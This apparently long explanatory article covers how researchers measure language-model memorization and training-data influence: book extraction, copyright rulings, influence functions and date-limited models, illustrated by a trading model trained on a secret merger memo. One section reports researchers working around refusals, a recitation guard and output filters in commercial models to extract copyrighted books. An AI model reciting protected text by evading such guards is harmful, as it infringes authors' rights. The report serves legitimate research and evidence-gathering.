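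The twin model is the smallest version of this comparison, with one model on each side. Zhang and colleagues warn that randomness in training makes a single pair too noisy to show the effect of one document. Their rankings of documents began to stabilize only when they compared groups of about a hundred models. Training that many large models takes a lot of compute. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) starts from the same definition but offers a more efficient measure.

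### What makes memorization more likely

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, four models of 125 million to 6 billion weights trained on the same 825-gigabyte collection. They deliberately included many long and repeated passages in their sample. On this sample, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

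The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but did so far more often when a passage occurred hundreds of times. They also reproduced more passages when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after reading 50 tokens of the original and 65 per cent after reading 450. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure understated what it had memorized.

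Repetition tends to lower a text's counterfactual memorization score. Among news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's score and its number of duplicates. If the investment firm's folder also holds five emails that quote the memo, the model is more likely to recite the memo, but the firm could truthfully report a low counterfactual score for it.

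Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models give slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training. The effect is too noisy to date a single document but is clear across many. It also usually survives further training. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and found strong statistical traces of the original training order in all but six.

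These results suggest that the model memorized the merger memo. A general model trained on the memo once, among trillions of tokens, would probably retain little of it. But the firm fine-tuned its model on a small folder at the end of training, and developers often train on such a folder several times. Zhang and colleagues found that memorization grows with each additional pass.

### How much a model can store

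A model cannot memorize everything. Morris and colleagues measured the limit by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of this size that trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly two thousand times as much.

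Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for models that had to memorize random labels. The experiments used different models and kinds of data, so there may be no single figure.

AI companies can fairly cite these limits against the claim that a model is a copy of its whole training set, but they do little to rule out a copy of one document. A 1,000-word memo takes up about 48,000 bits as plain text. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, storing it would take only about 60,000 of the model's 8 billion weights.

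Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with all duplicates removed. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. With enough data, it completed training passages no more often than passages it had never seen. In real training sets, however, a popular book may appear many times, whole or in quotations.

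### Books in models that anyone can download

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study shows how uneven the result is. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated p(z) for the 100 tokens at each position. This showed which parts a model had memorized and how strongly.

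Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages it would complete at least half the time covered 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta over its training data, the figure was 0.12 per cent. An average over the training set is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of any particular document.

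The researchers then tried to recover the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the book's first few words. The recovered text scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

Their controls make these findings convincing. They ran the same test on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one book in the collection, Phi 4 reproduced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended. In the example they describe in most detail, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, compared with the threshold of 0.1 per cent.

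The exceptions could include part of the memo. A bank's standard confidentiality notice may appear on hundreds of documents, so a model may recite it perfectly, but the price the buyer will pay appears only once. Extracting the notice would show that the model memorized part of the memo, but not that it memorized the buyer's price, which is what moves the shares.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models usually train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter the output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models on thirteen books. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The highest shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered were:

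| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused to continue the book's opening until the researchers got around the refusals. Gemini and Grok continued it when asked, but Gemini later stopped returning text because of a guard against reciting copyrighted material, and the researchers had to work around that too. They also limited the length of each response to avoid output filters. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, though, since 4 per cent of the Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words.

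The companies had not disclosed their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer that the books were in it. They argue that chance could not plausibly explain such long matches. As a check, they tried to recover text from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and got nothing.

### A fact without its wording

These studies look for reproduced wording because that is what copyright protects, whereas insider trading law is concerned with information. If a model can output the name of company A's future buyer and the price, it has the important information in the memo, even if it cannot reproduce a single sentence.

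Tests for exact wording miss memorized text that a model reproduces with only a few words changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B had memorized 1.42 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages when they required an exact match, and 2.57 per cent when they allowed small differences. For some passages, allowing these differences raised the probability of extraction from zero to more than 85 per cent.

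A paraphrase may share no measurable wording with its source. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they got no qualifying passages, but the model wrote scenes with the book's characters and events in different words. The researchers examined such passages only informally. The plot also appears in many summaries and reviews, so the model may have learned it without memorizing the novel.

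Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tested for knowledge of training data by hiding words that are hard to guess from their surroundings. They took passages from well-known books and from books too recent for GPT-4 to have seen. When GPT-4 correctly filled in at least two of the hidden words, the passage came from a well-known book 83 per cent of the time. A test that asked GPT-4 to continue the passage was right only 57 per cent of the time.

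They also used 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and, for comparison, 100 newer CNN articles. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer reproduced the *Times* articles exactly. The test with hidden words still gave some sign that it knew them, but only 65 per cent of the articles the test picked out were from the *Times*, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing, so the result is weak evidence about any single article.

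Counterfactual memorization adapts more easily to facts, because M does not have to measure wording. The firm could ask its model in several ways who will buy company A, and let M be the probability that it gives the right name. If M averages 0.40 for models trained with the memo and 0.03 for models trained without it, the model has gained information from the memo that it would otherwise lack. If both figures are 0.40, the public news was enough to identify the buyer, and the memo is not the reason the model can name it.

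### Recall that needs half the document

Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent with prompts of 800 tokens. But the prompts came from the book itself, and the researchers point out that nobody could use their main method to obtain a book without already having at least half of it. For a passage at the lowest probability they counted, a person would also need about 1,000 attempts and couldn't tell which one was right.

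Even when the user supplies most of the book, such a model still possesses the rest, because the missing text must come from its weights. The prompt does not contain that text and only helps the model find it. On the new books, the Llama models could not produce what came next, even when given 800 tokens of the original.

The same reasoning applies to the memo. Suppose someone prompts the model with the first page, which names both companies, and the model supplies the secret price from the second page. If models trained without the memo cannot do this, the price is in the weights. If the first page states the price and the model repeats it, the test is not evidence that the model learned the price in training.

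The firm's traders enter only public prices and news, never the page that would lead the model to state the memo's price. The model may therefore never tell them the price, even though it stores it. The memo could still affect the model's recommendations without the model recalling the price.

### When extraction fails

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter and refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues found more memorized text when they started from later chapters, so they do not conclude that the model had memorized only one chapter. A refusal shows how the model responds to a particular request, and the company can change that response without removing anything from the weights.

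The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Models that had recited almost nothing from copyrighted books could recite long passages after further training on other material, so the text must already have been in their weights.

Morris and colleagues found a similar gap without any refusals. In some of their small models, they could extract none of the training passages they tested, but they could still tell which passages had been in the training data. They checked only whether the model predicted a passage unusually well, and scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They expect this method to do no better than guessing on a typical passage from a large modern training set. It should work better on a small folder that a firm used in fine-tuning.

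If the model doesn't produce the memo when the firm's engineers ask for it, they have learned little about whether it possesses the information. They would have better evidence that it doesn't if its predictions about the merger matched those of models trained without the memo, though that evidence would cover only the questions they asked.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts have had to decide a version of this question in copyright cases. AI companies have long answered no. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

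The Munich Regional Court rejected that view in November 2025, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely intact in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that storing the lyrics in the weights, even only as numbers that determine probabilities, counts as copying, because a work can be copied into any medium if people can perceive it again with technical help. Both the model and its outputs could therefore infringe copyright. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the case was under appeal.

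The same court went further in *GEMA v. Suno* in 2026, a case about a music-generating service. It found four infringements involving six songs, including "reproduction through memorisation in the model in Germany", according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some of the original and stores the rest in a form that nobody can read directly, but is still a copy. The judges also heard about academic research on extraction. They ordered Suno to stop making the songs available and to disclose its revenues. The ruling could still be appealed as of 7 September.

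The comparison with an MP3 fits some books better than others. An MP3 file is made to play one recording and does so every time. Llama 3.1 70B comes close to this for the Harry Potter book but not for *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the same weights could be a copy of one book but not the other, so each author would have to prove their case separately.

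A week before the first Munich decision, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability had brought an infringing copy, the model, into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In her view, the weights held patterns learned from the pictures and had never stored the pictures themselves. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

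The two courts disagree about the nature of a model, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show the judges that ChatGPT reproduced its lyrics. Getty's remaining claim was that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright, which did not require showing that the weights stored its photographs. A British judge who saw a model reproduce a whole book from its first few words might well find that the weights had stored it. Evidence mattered in the United States too. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two American rulings on training they discuss, both from 2025, the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

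In 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled on a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training on copyrighted material infringes copyright, and call the outcome a narrow escape for OpenAI. The distinction between memory and retrieval matters for evidence in any such case, because a chatbot's quotation from an article it has just looked up does not show that the weights contain the article.

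None of these rulings would settle whether the investment firm's model possesses the merger memo. Copyright does not protect facts, so a court could correctly find that the weights contain no copy of the memo even if the model outputs the buyer's name and the price whenever anyone asks. A court could also find that the weights do contain a copy because the model outputs two pages of the bank's standard legal terms, even though those terms would be useless to a trader.

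## Measuring whether training data affected an output

The trading model may have recommended company A because of the public news, even if its weights contain the price from the merger memo. A model uses a document in an answer if a twin trained without that document would have answered the same input differently. The amount of use is p(x) − q(x), where x is that day's prices and news, p(x) is the probability that the firm's model recommends A, and q(x) is the probability that its twin does.

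On this definition, whether a model uses the memo depends on the input as well as the weights. With the same weights, the memo may determine the answer on a day with little news and make no difference on a day when every newspaper reports takeover rumours.

The definition also depends on the kind of twin. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave without some of the data from how one specific model would have behaved without it. Zhang and colleagues address the first question by averaging over many models, and Speck and Shepard address the second with paired runs that use a fixed seed. The firm wants to know why its own model recommended A, so it needs a twin of that specific model.

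### The cost of retraining

If the firm already suspects the memo, it can train one twin and reuse it for every question about the memo. If nobody knows which document to suspect, the firm needs a separate twin for each one. In *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), training a model with 1.3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, took about 2,000 hours of processor time. Training 10,000 such twins, one for each document in a modest archive, would take 20 million hours. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrained 270 models to check its results, but each had only 67 million weights. The same check on much larger models would have taken too much computation to be feasible.

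Researchers therefore try to estimate what retraining would show. They call this data attribution, and its best-known tool is the influence function.

### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions to measure how much one observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. Koh and Liang calculated what would happen if a training example counted very slightly more or less, instead of deleting it.

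Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that make the average loss J, the penalty on wrong predictions, as small as possible over n training examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Now give the memo, m, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(m, θ) instead. At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so the new best weights, θ_ε, satisfy:

∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(m, θ_ε) = 0

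At the old weights, ∇J was zero. After a small move it is roughly H × (θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. Putting this into the equation and solving for the move gives:

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ̂)

The gradient of the memo's loss, ∇L(m), measures how the memo pushes the weights during training. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that push into a change in the weights. The change is large in directions where the loss on the other training data is nearly flat, and small where that loss curves steeply.

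The last step is from the weights to the output. Let o be the recommendation to buy A, with loss L(o) = −log p(x). Its gradient, ∇L(o), shows how this loss responds to each weight. Deleting the memo means setting ε to −1/n, so:

change in L(o) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(o)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

The raised T means that, after H⁻¹ has acted on the second of the two lists of numbers, we multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is large and positive if the memo pushed the weights in a direction that made the recommendation more likely. If deleting the memo raises the loss by Δ, the twin's probability is q = p × e^(−Δ). A fall from 0.60 to 0.05 means the loss rose by about 2.5.

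### An example with five numbers

Take a model with a single weight, θ, that predicts the mean of its training data: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The mean is 10, which is the value that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². At θ = 10, the gradient for the example 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. The curvature is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The output is θ itself, so the output's gradient is also 1. The estimated effect of removing 30 is:

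(1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−20) = −4

The remaining four numbers have a mean of 5, so the true change is −5.

The estimate is too small because it assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight on 30 falls from one to zero. If 30 has weight w, the mean is (20 + 30w)/(4 + w), and its slope is 100/(4 + w)². The slope rises from 4 at w = 1 to 6.25 at w = 0. As w falls, the total weight shrinks, so each further reduction changes the mean more.

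With n numbers, the estimate falls short by 1/n of the true change. This is a fifth here, but a ten-thousandth with 10,000 numbers. This error hardly matters for a single document in a large training set, but neural networks introduce larger errors.

### From handwritten digits to language models

Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, whose loss has only one lowest point. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained. The actual changes in loss closely matched the method's estimates.

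The Hessian of a large model is too big to store. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by calculating only its effect on particular lists of numbers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds its curvature from much smaller tables. This made it possible to study language models with up to 52 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues found that a document's influence almost disappeared when its key phrases came in the opposite order to those in the query. A memo that names the buyer before company A might therefore score poorly on a question that names A first.

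The theory also assumes that training ends at a single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks have many such points, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Influence functions start from the trained weights, while retraining starts afresh. A correction that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the weights close to their trained values. When training was incomplete, retraining can change the model simply by training it for longer. Errors from the straight-line approximation and solving the equations inexactly were much smaller.

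They concluded that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question". The estimate describes the effect of adjusting the finished model to predict the memo less well while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation. This is useful to know, but it doesn't describe the twin, which never saw the memo. If later training built on what the model had learned from the memo, a small adjustment at the end may leave much of that in place.

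### How well the estimates predict retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers remove many random groups of documents, retrain without each group, and compare the results with the method's predictions. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the method put the results in exactly the right order and 0 is chance. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did this for GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and obtained these scores:

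| Method | What it examines | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, starts from the output and works backwards through every update, adding up how each training example affected the result. This gives the exact slope for that training run, without assuming that training reached a lowest point. For Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, they report a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual changes in output when they removed a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Older methods did no better than guessing on the same test. MAGIC becomes less accurate when more data is removed, for the same reason that the earlier estimate was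 −4 instead of −5.

One MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, but it scores every training document for a given output. This is worthwhile for a firm with one purchase to explain, but a firm with thousands would need a separate calculation for each. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) works towards scoring many outputs at once.

The memo is one document, so tests that remove a single document are more relevant to the firm. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed 50 passages one at a time from a training set of 512 and retrained GPT-2 after each removal. MAGIC scored 0.833, and AdamW-influence, which needs less compute, scored 0.845. Both scores are good, but the training run was very short.

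Tracing the effect of training data is much harder over long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch in 30,518 steps. As they worked backwards through training, the numbers grew by about 0.4 per cent per step, which multiplies them by more than 10⁵⁰ over the full run. Almost 45 per cent of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting this growth gave usable scores, but they barely predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. In a larger model, stretches of 100 steps gave correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. The firm's memo would be far harder to trace if it had entered somewhere in months of pre-training rather than in a short fine-tuning run, where the method can work well.

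Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with correlations no higher than 0.09. A high score for the memo is therefore evidence about the specific model the firm used, which the firm could not get by scoring a replacement trained with a different seed.

### Finding the document behind a fact

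*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the highest-scoring documents are the ones that contain the relevant information. The researchers trained pairs of small models, one on the whole collection and the other without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many that mentioned only one part. For facts that only the first model had learned, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence. At most 35 per cent of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact.

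Many of the others mentioned only one part. They may have influenced the output, because training on many texts about Paris makes a model more likely to answer "Paris". But an investigator who expected to find the memo at the top of the list might instead find ordinary news about company A.

When the researchers removed the supporting text, accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent on the facts that at least ten sentences had supported in the larger of their two collections. The model trained without that text lost 52 facts that the first model had learned, but it gained about 30 others, partly because the removal also took away some text that suggested wrong answers. Some of these changes may be chance, since the researchers trained only one pair of models at each size and shuffled the data differently for each model. Still, the second model often gave the right answer without the sentences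 that seemed necessary. If the firm's twin can still name A's buyer, it may have learned the name from a document that the firm forgot to remove, or worked it out from public clues.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason why standard methods give low scores to documents that a model has learned well. The usual gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives the memo's price a probability of 0.99, the price contributes only a hundredth of what it otherwise would. A thoroughly memorized memo can therefore have a very low influence score.

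The researchers removed this factor and scored each document by its few most influential tokens instead of averaging them all. With both changes, the share of relevant documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. They also tested the corrected gradient by retraining the model on a different collection of facts, leaving out the documents that TRAK, an older method, ranked highest. The model's accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the correction, compared with 8 per cent without it. A simple keyword search also did well in their main tests, so the firm should search its folder for the names of both companies before calculating any gradients.

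### Two copies of the memo

Suppose the folder held two copies of the memo, one from the bankers and one from a lawyer's files. The model recommends A with probability 0.60 when it has one or both copies, and 0.05 when it has neither. Removing either copy alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so each copy has an effect of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.55. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause "overdetermined".

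Quirke and colleagues point out that attribution methods generally assume the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. Here that sum is zero. Dai and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among the limits of influence functions. Yu and colleagues measured a related problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and varying the number of differently worded documents about each one. When they increased the number from one to fifty, the share of relevant documents found fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK.

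The twin's training data must therefore exclude both copies and the analyst's email about the memo. If a newspaper had lawfully published the same details, the twin's data would still include that article. A difference of zero would then be correct, because the secret copies gave the firm's model no details that weren't in the article.

Removing both copies shows that the information mattered, but not how to divide responsibility if the copies came from different suppliers. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. Whichever copy is added first raises the probability by 0.55 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.275. This division is fair, but calculating it exactly for n documents takes 2ⁿ training runs, which would be more than a million for twenty documents.

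### When the public news was enough

Now suppose either the memo or the public news alone would have been enough to produce the recommendation. Both p and q are 0.60, so by this definition the model did not use the memo. But the firm's model may have reached its answer through what it learned from the memo, while the twin reached the same answer through the news. The definition does not distinguish this case from one where both models relied on the news, because it compares only their answers.

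To learn more, the firm could run both models on that day's prices with the takeover rumours removed. If its own model still recommends A and the twin does not, that is evidence that the memo could have produced the advice without them, but it does not prove that the memo affected the advice given that day.

The firm should also compare the whole recommendation. Both models may choose A, but the firm's model may advise buying 50,000 shares today while the twin advises buying 10,000 next week. The memo would then have affected the size and timing of the trade, but not the choice of company. Similarly, Pegram had planned to sell Comptronix shares, but the bad news could have made him sell sooner. How large a difference should count in court is a legal question.

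### Many small influences

Sometimes no single document has much effect, but many together do. Suppose the firm also trained its model on 1,000 confidential client emails, and each raised the probability of recommending A by 0.0005. No test of one email could distinguish that effect from the randomness of training. If the effects add up, removing all the emails would lower the probability by 0.5.

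Lee and colleagues found that the scores of individual training examples can be poor predictors of their effect as a group. Half of their training text was arithmetic in four formats, including worked examples. Many worked examples scored as very helpful and many as very harmful, so their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers removed all the worked examples partway through training, the final model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The test used the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out its answers.

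Influence scores can still help choose which group to remove. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on biosecurity text, then retrained it without the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth. The firm could similarly score its whole folder, remove the suspicious documents together and train one twin without them. This would need far fewer training runs than testing each document separately, and the firm would not have to trust the scores.

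### Models that stop at a date

Finance researchers want to test whether a language model can predict share prices, but a model that has read about 2018 may recall what happened that year instead of predicting it. To avoid this problem, called lookahead bias, they have trained models only on text from before a given date. Researchers can compare one of these models with a roughly similar model that also trained on later text, treating the later text as the prohibited data.

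Yan and colleagues trained twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. For each model, they used only web pages that a program had collected by its cutoff. Instruction-following examples were harder to find, because a modern model that writes them may add later knowledge. The researchers therefore limited the examples to words from the dated source document and a fixed list of connecting words.

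The models then rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. Each headline went to a model whose training data ended the year before. When a model's rating was one standard deviation more favourable, the next day's return was 28.3 basis points higher on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For the 2024 model, trained on text covering the whole period, the figure was 33.0 basis points on the same headlines.

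Yan and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the two models' ratings helped to predict returns. They found a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation and attributed it to lookahead bias, but this figure probably overstates the bias. Two imperfect ratings of the same headline usually predict better together than one does alone, so adding a second model with the same cutoff might also have produced a premium. Comparing two models with the same cutoff but different seeds would show how large that premium is. The direct gap of 4.7 basis points avoids this problem, though some of it could arise because the 2024 model was also slightly better at general language tests.

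An earlier comparison found less bias. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) predicted next-day returns from financial news about as well with a date-limited model as with leading models that had no such limit. They called the bias modest, but stressed that it depends on the model and the task. Their method uses a separate statistical model to turn the language model's output into a forecast, and this statistical model can compensate for the language model's weaker language skills.

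Differences in ability between models can easily look like effects of their training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring lookahead bias by comparing its date-limited models, called ChronoGPT-Instruct, with ordinary models of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In Yan and colleagues' headline test, ChronoGPT-Instruct scored 5.8 basis points and the Llama model 29.5. That gap shouldn't be attributed to hindsight, because Yan and colleagues' own date-limited models scored 28.3 without any. ChronoGPT-Instruct and the Llama model differ in much more than their training dates, so neither can serve as a control for the other.

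Declared cutoff dates need checking too. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. They found a drop at September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, although they list its declared cutoff as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, possibly because its developer trained it in several stages. A model may therefore know little about the last months before its declared cutoff, or have learned about them from only a few sources. To check their own models, Yan and colleagues measured how well the models predicted headlines from each quarter. The predictions became steadily worse after the cutoff.

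The firm could take a model whose training data ended before the bankers wrote the memo and give it the same prices and news as its own model. If the older model also recommends A, the public information was enough for at least one model to recommend A without having seen the memo. If it doesn't, the firm learns less, because the older model lacks the memo, the rest of the folder, and all public text that appeared after its cutoff, and any of these could explain the difference.

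## Effects of training data that no one can see in the output

Suppose the twin shows that the memo did make the firm's model more likely to recommend company A. Neither the day's news nor the recommendation mentions a merger, so someone who read only the model's inputs and outputs would have no reason to suspect the memo. Researchers have deliberately created hidden effects like this with training data they chose, so that they could tell what caused them.

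### Facts that no document states

Even if the firm deletes the memo before training, the model might still learn about the merger, because other papers in the folder could contain hints, such as a record of a lawyer's trips to A's headquarters or an invoice for valuing A's factories. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can combine such hints during training, an ability called inductive out-of-context reasoning.

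Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no training document said so. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. They then asked what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt. On average, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time.

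The models wrote out no reasoning, and they probably identified the cities during training rather than when they answered. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when the researchers put as many as 200 of the training documents in its prompt. A firm that logged every input and all written reasoning would therefore have no record of the model inferring the conclusion from the hints.

Another task required the models to combine very weak evidence. Some were trained on single tosses of a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, and others on single tosses of a coin with an 80 per cent chance. Telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models often gave wrong answers about the coin's bias, but from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5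 and all 8 for GPT-4. The thousand client emails in the earlier example could affect a trading model in the same way, even if no single email had much effect.

These results do not show that a model would work out the merger from an ordinary folder. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models about 5,000 examples for each city and nothing irrelevant, while the firm's folder might hold five hints among thousands of other documents. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to succeed in such realistic cases. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they still often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. Using the memo itself takes only a short step of reasoning, because it gives a price well above the current one.

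Models may also learn more from sources that other training data have shown to be reliable, according to evidence cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). If the folder also held the same bankers' old memos about earlier mergers, along with news reports that those mergers had gone ahead, the model might learn more from the new memo.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests that what the model learns can be very simple. In several of these tasks, the researchers produced the same behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. For the cities, they added it only where the code name appeared. Training on the memo might similarly push the model slightly towards "good investment" whenever it reads A's name, without storing a sentence about a merger that anyone could extract.

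### Favouring A without stating the merger

Treutlein and colleagues also found that a model can follow a rule well even when it describes the rule badly. They trained models on the results of two unnamed arithmetic rules, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the results almost perfectly. It did poorly when asked to pick the two rules from a list of five, though it chose the right pair more often than the average pair.

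In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught models to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but the models' score for listing the forbidden ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The models did better at other kinds of self-report, so an investigator should ask a model about the merger in several ways.

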